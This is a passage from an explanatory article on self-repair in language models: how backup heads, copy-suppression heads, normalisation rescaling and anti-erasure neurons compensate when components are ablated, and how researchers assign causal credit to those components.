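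To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all layers after the ablated one. In the middle layers, stronger attention and weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation removed. At layer 23, a straight line fitted to the compensation against the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. This means the compensation there was very predictable, not that it restored 92% of the logit. The slope of such lines was below one at every layer after layer 13, so repair was incomplete on average.

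The mix of attention and MLP responses also changed with depth. When they ablated early layers, attention supplied much more of the response, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The compensation was therefore most regular where almost no attention layer took over from another. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and one kind of prompt, and did not determine what the responding heads and MLPs detect in the residual stream.

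### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues explained part of the weakening opposition by working out what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does on ordinary text. Earlier components often predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they raise the logit of "love". In a behaviour called copy suppression, head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that logit, which helps the model predict "war".

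The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream predicted a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it attended most to that same token. In a sample of real-text completions drawn from the 5% where the head had the greatest effect, 80% showed all the steps of copy suppression.

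The head's output therefore depends on what earlier components predict. Suppose that the name movers add 3 to the score for "Mary" and the suppressing heads subtract 1. Ablating the name movers removes the 3, but "Mary" is then no longer a strong prediction, so the suppressing heads stop subtracting 1 and the score falls by only 2. The name movers' direct effect is 3, and their removal effect is 2. Both numbers are correct, and no other component has taken over the name movers' job.

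McDougall and colleagues then calculated how much of the self-repair in the IOI task comes from this. For every component after the name movers, they recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three heads. They divided each component's gain by the sum of all the gains. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39%. The backup heads work in the opposite way:

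| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | When the head attends to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more | Lower its logit | Lower it less |
| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less | Raise its logit | Raise it more |

The name movers' output thus directs attention away from "Mary" in the backup heads and towards it in the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the signal is the prediction of "Mary", which has its own direction in the residual stream. They split the change caused by the ablation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and passed each to the later heads separately. For most backup heads, leaving out the "Mary" direction made little difference. Something else in the name movers' output controls them, and McDougall and colleagues could not identify it. Even for head 10.7,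 the part at right angles mattered slightly more than the part along the "Mary" direction.

Suppressing heads also repair one another when one is ablated. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, the token is no longer a strong prediction, so head 11.10 attends to it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this accounts for up to half of the effect that 10.7 has on the loss through later components. The mechanism isn't unique to GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the same weight test picked out two of the three heads that most reduce the right answer's score in IOI. The pattern is weaker in Pythia, a family of open models trained without dropout.

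### Single heads on ordinary text

The studies above used narrow prompts and ablated either whole layers or heads chosen for their importance. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, on general text like that used in pretraining. They measured self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit predicted from the head's direct effect, minus the actual drop.

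Self-repair appeared across the models, but it did not restore the head's full direct effect on the logit. It also varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot, so that ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Most heads have a direct effect near zero on most tokens, and expressing self-repair as a percentage of such a small number can give enormous values. Rushing and Nanda therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, which means their percentages do not describe a head's typical behaviour.

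They isolated two mechanisms. One involves no response from any attention head or neuron.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller σ and everything that remains counts for more. Take a head in the last layer of a model in which nothing else responds to the ablation. Write σ′ for the size after ablation, d for the head's direct effect and d′ for the direct effect of its replacement, both measured with the intact σ. Then

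change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × intact logit + (σ/σ′) × (d′ − d)

The first term is the boost to everything else, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution. Suppose the intact logit difference is 10, the head supplies 1 of that, and the replacement supplies 0. If σ didn't change, the logit difference would fall to 9. The table shows what happens when σ does change.

| σ/σ′ | Logit difference after ablation | Removal effect | Share of the loss repaired |
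|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.02 | 9.18 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 1.05 | 9.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 1.12 | 10.08 | −0.08 | 108% |
| 0.98 | 8.82 | 1.18 | −18% |

Rushing and Nanda found that ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M shrank the residual stream by around 5%. They also found that zero ablation generally changes the stream's size more than other ablation methods do, so part of the repair depends on the method.

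The amount of repair depends on what the other components supply and hardly at all on the head. Self-repair can therefore overshoot. If the head in the example supplied 0.2 instead of 1, a ratio of 1.05 would turn the remaining 9.8 into 10.29, and ablating a helpful head would improve the prediction. Rescaling also can't restore a correct prediction that depended on the head. If the other components favour the wrong answer by 2, a ratio of 1.05 increases that margin to 2.1.

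### Why frozen-scale attribution misstates the direct effect

Direct logit attribution, the usual way to measure direct effects, takes a component's term in the sum of logits, with σ frozen at its intact value. For the head in the example, this gives a direct effect of 1 in every row of the table.

A component's direct effect, in the causal sense, is the drop in the output when we delete the component's output from the final stream and let the model normalise the rest. In the example, nothing else responds, so this is the removal effect in the third column, which runs from −0.08 to 1.18. Attribution leaves out the head's contribution to σ, through which the head affects every other component's term. In GPT-2 small, the two measures differ by about 50% on average across heads.

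For some components, direct logit attribution misses the entire effect on the output. A neuron can write into directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, so the method assigns it a direct effect of zero. The neuron still makes the residual stream larger, which pulls all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

The frozen scale also affects what counts as self-repair. If we take the direct effect from the intact run and the removal effect from a real ablated run, the gap between them includes any change in σ, even if every other head and neuron had the same output in both runs. Rushing and Nanda therefore count the change in σ as a source of repair separate from changes in later heads and MLP layers.

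They put its size at about 30%, but not always as a percentage of the same quantity. One passage gives around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, and another gives up to around 30% of the self-repair. If self-repair restored half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the self-repair. The abstract of the published version gives no figure.

The averaging also raises the number, because Rushing and Nanda calculated the share separately for each token and capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. If rescaling offset 60% of the direct effect on one token and added 40% to the damage on another, the true average would be 10%, but the capped average would be 30%. They note that the result might also mean rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as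 a precise measurement.

Other experiments attributed less to the scale. In the control by Gong and colleagues, freezing the scale removed only about a fifth of the growth in the backup heads' effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the share at no more than 4.5% of the responses it checked, in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. That experiment moved one or two neurons towards their values on a matching prompt, which presumably changes the size of the stream much less than removing a whole head does.

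### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism that Rushing and Nanda isolated is the weakening of erasure, which the Hydra study had found in whole MLP layers and which they traced to single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On each token they picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most. In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. They call this anti-erasure. It follows the same arithmetic as copy suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

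A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons offset 10% of head 30.8's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. However, the largest rise among thousands of neurons will be large even if the changes are partly random. About 40% of the layer's neurons also changed slightly, some up and some down, and these changes partly cancelled, so the gains of the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

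The neurons involved also differ from token to token. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so a fixed set of repair neurons seems unlikely. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of tokens, and that each contributes to self-repair only on the tokens it normally suppresses.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

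Developers don't train language models to keep working when an attention head is removed. McGrath and colleagues point out that protecting against an event that never occurs in use seems to waste parameters. Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for self-repair.

The first proposed explanation is that dropout trains networks to be redundant. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and can repair itself, so dropout isn't necessary. It may still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2, which OpenAI trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training itself occasionally breaks components, and that this natural form of dropout favors networks that can compensate.

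Evidence on neighbouring layers also counts against dropout as the main cause of self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions in which adjacent layers write, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 exactly opposite). The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which use dropout after their attention and MLP blocks. Dropout seems to go with less of this opposition, which may contribute to self-repair. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about dropout.

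The second explanation, which Rushing and Nanda favour, is iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the output and each layer reduces the remaining error, so several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. The first head to do it also writes a signal to the stream that keeps later heads from repeating it. If that head is removed, the information that triggers the job is still in the stream, and a later head does the job instead.

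Several findings fit the idea that a head contributes less when its input signals that the job is already done. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. They start to copy names in the IOI task too if we give them the residual stream that the name movers read, which amounts to deleting every layer in between. The IOI table above shows that the name movers' output lowers the backups' attention to the name, as this idea predicts. Rushing and Nanda also added some heads' own outputs back into their inputs and found that the direct effect of some of these heads fell. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, it fell in proportion to how much they added.

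Other findings don't fit iterative inference. Adding a head's output to its own input made some heads stronger instead of weaker. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that other components don't seem to make up for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. The S-inhibition heads don't look like one of several attempts at a task either, since they depend on earlier heads. Iterative inference would explain repair among late heads that write the answer, but it explains much less about the middle of a circuit.

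The third explanation is that repair is a by-product of something useful in the intact model. Rescaling is the clearest case, since it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation alone. Rushing and Nanda add that apparent repair may sometimes be an accident of the unnatural state that an ablation creates.

For suppression, the by-product account needs a reason why training would create components that work against likely answers. McDougall and colleagues put forward three, all of which they call speculative:

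- **Overconfidence.** Once a model is nearly certain, more certainty gains almost nothing if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 is enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. But this may be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason.
- **Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and suppression would correct the excess. "All's fair in love and" is an example. Checking whether the two kinds of head appear together during training would test this.
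- **Tied embeddings.** GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, which by itself favours repeating the current token. This can't be the whole explanation, because models with separate matrices also have suppressing heads, though weaker ones.

The layer study gives more direct evidence that opposition exists before any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues followed three models from the OLMo family through pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, opposition between neighbouring layers was absent 5% of the way through, visible at 21%, and stronger after that. They then multiplied one layer's contribution by amounts between 0 and 2 and measured what the next layer wrote in response. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they strengthened the contribution. When they deleted the contribution, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead, most strongly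 in early layers.

That last response is what self-repair would look like from the next layer, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that it may come from a different mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and treats compensation as the release of opposition already present in the intact model. But opposition between layers can't explain the first case researchers found, in GPT-2, because that model lacks it.

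## Does compensation start with the damage, or was it there before?

Researchers explain self-repair in two ways. In the recruitment account, some components contribute little or nothing in the intact model and start to contribute because of the damage. Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers this way, as a dormant branch that the ablation activates. In the release account, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* defends, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the lost signal, and their opposition shrinks with it.

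The removal effect can't distinguish release from recruitment, just as it couldn't distinguish erasure from self-repair in the earlier toy network. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference. In the release case, another head subtracts 1 while the name movers are active and does nothing otherwise. In the recruitment case, the other head does nothing while the name movers are active and adds 1 once they are removed. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2 in both cases.

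| | Release | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Name movers ablated | 0 | 1 |
| Other head ablated | 3 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect of the name movers | 2 | 2 |
| Removal effect of the other head | −1 | 0 |
| Joint effect | 2 | 3 |
| Interaction | +1 | +1 |

In both cases the name movers have a direct effect of 3, a removal effect of 2, and an interaction of +1 with the other head. The cases differ in the other head's contribution before any damage, and therefore in the joint effect. So one way to tell them apart is to measure what the responding components contribute in the intact model.

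Another test is to damage the name movers by degrees. A component whose contribution changes in proportion to the signal responds to slight damage, whereas one that switches on when the signal fails responds only once the damage passes some level. Deleting the name movers entirely can't distinguish the two, because it gives only one measurement before and one after.

### Splitting the repair into parts

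Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out where the repair comes from on IOI prompts. They damaged what they call retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. They picked out copy-suppression heads by testing the weights. Then they recorded each component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the damage, always using the intact run's normalisation scale. These numbers satisfy

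output harm = removed contribution − suppression release − backup response − normalisation change

Output harm is the fall in the logit difference. The removed contribution is the fall in the direct contributions of the damaged heads. Suppression release is how much less negative the contributions of the copy-suppression heads become. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other attention heads and MLP layers, including any undamaged retrieval heads. The normalisation change is the part of the score that these contributions, measured at the intact scale, do not account for. In the toy cases, the release model gives 2 = 3 − 1 − 0 − 0 and the recruitment model gives 2 = 3 − 0 − 1 − 0.

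The equation holds for any model because the last term absorbs the remainder. It shows which components changed but not why.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions. The rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from suppression release, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The suppressing heads lower the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so the ablation had already released more than three quarters of what they could release without starting to raise the logit difference. When they zeroed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice the release.

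About a third of the repair in GPT-2 XL is therefore release. The 0.51 is harder to classify, because the backup response doesn't measure only recruitment. It rises when a new head becomes active, but also when an MLP layer erases less after the damage or a suppressing head that failed the weight test suppresses less. It is also a net figure, so components that respond in opposite directions cancel.

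### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. They measured each model at the point where ablation had removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, interpolating between neighbouring ablations. Ablating the same number of heads would have damaged some models more than others, since the top ten heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model. The smallest model repaired about 0.55 logits, ending up slightly better than before the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output still lost 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

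Much of the gap between the models comes from how much suppression each has available to release. The suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits (a quarter of its intact value) in the smallest model and by 0.2 logits (5%) in the largest. After release, about 27% of the removed contribution was still missing in the smallest model and nearly 90% in the largest.

A second experiment gives the full split. Gupta and colleagues chose the heads and the strength of the damage on 1,000 prompts, aiming for a removed contribution of about 0.8 logits, and then measured everything on 2,000 new prompts. The middle columns are the amounts that each source restored, in logits:

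| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Suppression release | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Output harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
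| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repair all of the damage, and the three larger ones repair less than half of it. The source of the repair differs among the smaller models, even though they belong to one family and were trained on identical data. Release supplies most of the repair at 410M and none at 1B or 1.4B, where other attention heads supply nearly all of it.

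At 1B, a single head accounts for at least 90% of the increases among the other attention heads. A rise of that size could come from a dormant head that became active or from a suppressing head that the weight test missed, and the totals don't distinguish the two.

Attention heads in the larger models respond considerably even though the net response is small. In the 12B model, it takes 34 heads to cover 90% of the increases. When Gupta and colleagues kept those 34 heads from responding by holding them at their intact outputs, the harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net attention response was only 0.07. The responding heads therefore still protect the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may cancel most of their help, but they did not test this.

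Holding heads fixed also shows that sources of repair can replace one another. At 1B, fixing the one responding head raised the harm by only 0.10 logits, although that head supplied most of the repair. Fixing the suppressing heads as well raised the harm to 0.82, about the full removed contribution. The suppressing heads released nothing while the responding head was free to respond, but presumably released a great deal once it was fixed. The split in the table therefore depends on which components are free to respond, just as a removal effect does.

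The reason larger models would need less suppression is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit difference after each layer, as though the model stopped there. In the four smaller models it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. They propose that smaller models overshoot and rely on late suppression to correct this. In four of the models, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but this association doesn't establish that one causes the other. The overshoot also disappears if the correct name's logit is compared with the average logit of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name's logit.

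Meta's OPT models show a similar trend. At a removed contribution of 0.5 logits, the part left after release grew with size across four models, and in the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the suppressing heads added slightly to the damage. But size can't be the only factor. Pythia-6.9B repaired about a third of the removed contribution, while repair in the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla model was about 70%, though the Chinchilla experiment ablated whole layers, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

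### Weakened heads

A model can compensate even when the impaired component is still running. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes each weight less precise. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the ten top retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up about two thirds of the loss.

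With better settings, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, and from 0.41 in OPT-125M to 0.98 in OPT-6.7B. The number of heads removed was chosen to bring their total contribution as close as possible to 0.5 logits. A developer who finds that quantisation hardly hurts a small model can't assume the same for a larger one, because the small model's score reflects repair as well as damage.

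Results were less regular when Gupta and colleagues pruned the models by zeroing half of each model's attention heads. When the removed half included many of the top retrieval heads, the repair was smaller in larger models. When they removed heads at random, the repair varied around zero with no clear trend.

Other components responded even though these heads were only weakened. We would expect this if compensation is a matter of degree, but we can't tell from one level of damage per model how the response changes with the amount of damage.

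### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures that shape. Take a neuron and a pair of prompts with opposite answers. The neuron's activation is a on the prompt of interest and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint of the two. If we set the activation to any value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its intact value. At λ = −1 it has its value on the partner prompt, so its signal is fully inverted. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint between the two values and carries no information about which of the two prompts the model was given.

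Every way of ablating the neuron falls somewhere on this scale. If the activation is 4 on one prompt and 2 on the other, and its average over the data is 3, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and zero ablation gives 2 × 3 / (2 − 4) = −3. Zero ablation therefore injects the opposite signal at three times the original strength, instead of only removing the signal. For another pair, with activations of 3.2 and 3.0, mean ablation gives a dose of −1 because the pair's contrast is small.

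The experiment used four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) that judged factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score is the logit for the right verdict minus the logit for the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, account for 53–57% of the score.

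The paper then picked out other directions from the weights alone, before running any dose. These are the neurons, and the single output directions of attention heads and MLP layers, that most strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. The core can influence 81 of them.

Measuring one direction takes two steps. The first sets the core to a chosen dose. The second replaces the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, which runs at the mirror-image dose, and records how much of the margin disappears. A positive contribution means that the direction supports the correct verdict. The paper's claim is that between doses of 1 and −1,

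contribution = own part + slope × λ

where the own part is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict.

A neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model illustrates the equation. On true statements, its fitted own part is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16. The fitted line gives a contribution of −2.94 in the intact model (measured −2.86), −1.78 at a dose of 0, and −0.62 at full inversion (measured −0.50). Removing the core's signal would raise this neuron's contribution by about 1.2 logits, which a researcher could record as self-repair even though the neuron still lowers the margin.

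Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights because they contribute more as the core's signal falls. The other 16 are relays, which pass the core's signal on and contribute less as it falls. Of the 13 without a reliable slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

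Two further results suggest that the coupling is a property of the trained network and not of the experiment. The same directions responded in the base versions of the four models, before instruction tuning. The size of the slope also correlated, at 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model, with how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions the later component reads from. This match is computed from the weights alone. However, it can't predict the sign of the slope, and it correlates about as well with the direction's effect in the intact model.

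### How straight the line is

The paper fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

These numbers are weaker evidence for a proportional response than they look. Suppose a component contributes nothing until the core's signal is gone, at a dose of 0, and its contribution then rises steadily to 1 at full inversion. A line fitted with equal weights to its values at the three main doses would be off by 0.08, or 8% of the range, at both half doses. A component that switches on midway would therefore pass the test about as well as the typical direction did.

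The paper's four example neurons, all selected from among its best fits, follow the line more closely. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral examples, no half dose missed the line by more than 2.4% of the range. A component that switches on midway could not fit that closely. In the Gemma example, half doses missed by up to 7.2%.

The paper itself concludes only that the response is smooth and roughly linear, not that a straight line is better than other smooth curves. Linear interpolation between the two neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, so the response has some real curvature. Beyond full inversion, the response levels off for most directions and the fitted line fails. Many ordinary zero ablations are in that region.

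The contributions in the intact model are firmer evidence for the release reading. Before any intervention, the featured neurons already push against the verdict by 0.1 to 5.7 logits, with their effects on true and false statements added together. A dormant component would have no effect in the intact model.

The study has other limits:

- It covers one task, with the answer read at a single token.
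- The directions had to have readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection. Components that don't write words like "true" or "wrong" may behave differently.
- The effects are modest. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the compensating directions restored 6–11% of the margin that the intervention destroyed. In Llama, the strongest counterweight went from −0.10 to +0.25 while the margin fell by about 20 logits.
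- The finding that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response comes from one neuron in each of three models, measured on 50 pairs. The paper notes that it doesn't carry over to deletion.

### Backup heads under both tests

The paper repeated the dose experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen and labelled the components. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each pair of prompts was the same sentence with the two names swapped. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 could respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

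The count of seven depends on the choice of reference values, and with a different choice all ten heads pass. In the original count, head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, fails because its response is curved. It receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7, and when the paper included 10.7 in the core, the response of 11.10 became a straight line nearly four times as steep.

A negative slope doesn't show that a head opposes the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0, one of the seven, is itself a name mover and raises the right name's logit. Its slope is negative because it contributes more when the other two name movers are weaker, so it behaves more like a partial substitute for them. Head 10.7 is a counterweight in the usual sense, because it works against another component's signal. The paper calls both heads counterweights, so the finding that all seven are counterweights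 doesn't by itself favour release over recruitment.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same heads differently. They measured the effect of removing each backup head in the intact model and again after ablating all three name movers, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with the name movers. The table shows their results next to the dose slopes.

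| Head | Role | Dose slope | Removal effect, intact | Removal effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.25 | 0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.10 | Backup, like a name mover | −0.018 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.6 | Backup, like a name mover | −0.012 (not reliable) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
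| 10.1 | Backup, like a name mover | −0.004 (not reliable) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.7 | Backup | Core can't reach it | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 9.0 | Backup, like a name mover | Core can't reach it | −0.02 | −0.02 |

In both experiments, head 10.7 responds most, followed by 11.2 and then 10.2, even though the ablations were different. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond in either.

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, are poor backups. Removing any one of them has nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Restoring one alone in a corrupted run has a larger effect than removing it, which suggests that something other than the name movers can do its work. The backups that respond most when the name movers are removed, 10.2 and 11.2, behave less like name movers.

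Head 10.2 comes closest to the dormant backup of the recruitment reading, since its removal effect is only 0.05 in the intact model and grows to 0.31 after the damage. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 don't fit either reading alone. Both lower the score in the intact model, so part of their change is release, but release can raise a head's contribution only up to zero. Head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, a change we can split into 0.36 logits of lost opposition and 0.24 logits of new help. For head 10.7, the two parts are 1.25 and 0.27.

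The methods give different results for head 10.6. Ablating the name movers triples its direct contribution and raises its removal effect by 0.10, but the dose experiment found no reliable response. One explanation is that the experiments remove different things. Exchanging the names changes only the part of the name movers' output that depends on which name is right, while deleting the name movers also removes whatever they write on both prompts. A neuron's activation is a single number, so every ablation of it lies on the dose scale, but an attention head writes a vector, and the zero vector will rarely lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts.

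That explanation fits the finding by McDougall and colleagues that most backup heads respond to something other than the predicted name. An experiment by Gupta and colleagues on the Pythia models is also consistent with it. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads only. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieval heads' signal. The backup heads, which contributed more after a full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to changes that the damage causes elsewhere in the network. Release may therefore explain the suppressing heads well but the backups poorly.

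### What each reading means for credit

In the opening example, the name movers have a direct effect of 3 and a removal effect of 2. Whether 3 is too high or 2 is too low as a measure of their share depends on what causes the gap.

If the cause is release, the suppressing head's −1 exists only because the name movers are active. The intact model scores 2, and deleting the name movers lowers the score by 2, whether or not we also delete the suppressing head. The removal effect is then the net value of the name movers and masks nothing, while the direct effect leaves out the −1 they cause. We could instead credit the name movers with 3 and the suppressing head with −1. Both divisions add up to 2, but the second implies that the model would do better without the suppressing head. That is true on this task but may be false on ordinary text, where suppression often helps.

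If the cause is recruitment, the name movers produce the whole score of 3 in the intact model, so their removal effect of 2 understates their contribution. The backup produces none of the score, and ablating it alone does not lower the score. The backup still matters to a researcher who wants to know what the behaviour depends on, because the score falls by the full 3 only when both are ablated.

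In a real model both corrections apply at once and in opposite directions. The ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL had a gap of 0.97 logits between their direct contribution and the harm done by removing them. The 0.32 of suppression release is subtracted from their direct contribution, because the suppression came with that contribution. Any part of the 0.51 backup response that is recruitment counts in their favour.

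How much credit a component gets depends on the answer, most clearly in the two smallest Pythia models. Removing retrieval heads that contribute about 0.8 logits did no harm in either model, so their removal effect gives them no credit. At 410M, most of the repair was release, and subtracting it leaves the heads with a credit of about 0.21 logits. At 1B, the suppressing heads released nothing, and one other head supplied most of the repair. If that head was silent before the damage, the retrieval heads' credit is about 0.84. If it was a suppressing head that the selection missed, its release must be subtracted too, and their credit drops to about −0.3.

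## How can a component be scored when another would replace it?

Removing a component can leave a network's performance unchanged because another component makes up for the loss. Philosophers of causation encountered the same difficulty much earlier, since an event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Two methods from 2026 apply their ideas to neural networks. One searches for the components that would replace an ablated one, and the other prevents the replacement while measuring the damage.

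### Two rocks and a bottle

A common test of whether an event caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Ablating one component at a time applies this "but-for" test to a network. The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. In a case of overdetermination, both rocks arrive together and either would have been enough, so neither throw passes.

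Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles preemption by writing the story as equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

On this definition, an event caused an outcome if both happened and the outcome no longer happens when we change the event while holding some other variables at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. The held variables, their values and the changed value of the event form a witness. Interpretability researchers use "witness" more loosely, for a component that they hold at its original value while they intervene elsewhere.

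Billy's miss is the witness for Suzy's throw. If we hold "Billy hits" at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw has no witness, because Suzy's rock hit and the bottle shatters whatever Billy does, even if we hold other variables at their actual values. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) automates the search for what to hold fixed, and it finds Billy's miss in this example.

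Halpern's earlier work with Judea Pearl allowed a wider range of changes, including a world in which Billy doesn't throw, where Suzy's throw passes the but-for test. But if we may also remove Suzy's throw, Billy's passes too, so the earlier definitions needed extra conditions to exclude him. In a network, we can likewise measure what the main component contributed by holding a backup at its intact output, or what the backup could contribute by removing the main component.

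Witnesses don't resolve every case. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur. Holding the match at its actual value doesn't make the fire depend on the lightning, because the match still starts it. On Halpern's definition, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If it has a separate variable for "the match started the fire alone", that variable's actual value is 0. Holding it at 0 and removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning counts as a cause in its own right.

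*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to the witness in the bottle case. In the standard model, Billy misses only when Suzy has already broken the bottle, so the paper argues that a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy still misses is too far from the actual one to support the verdict. The same worry applies to networks, because removing some heads while holding their backup head at its output from the intact run puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself.

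### What pinning does to the credit

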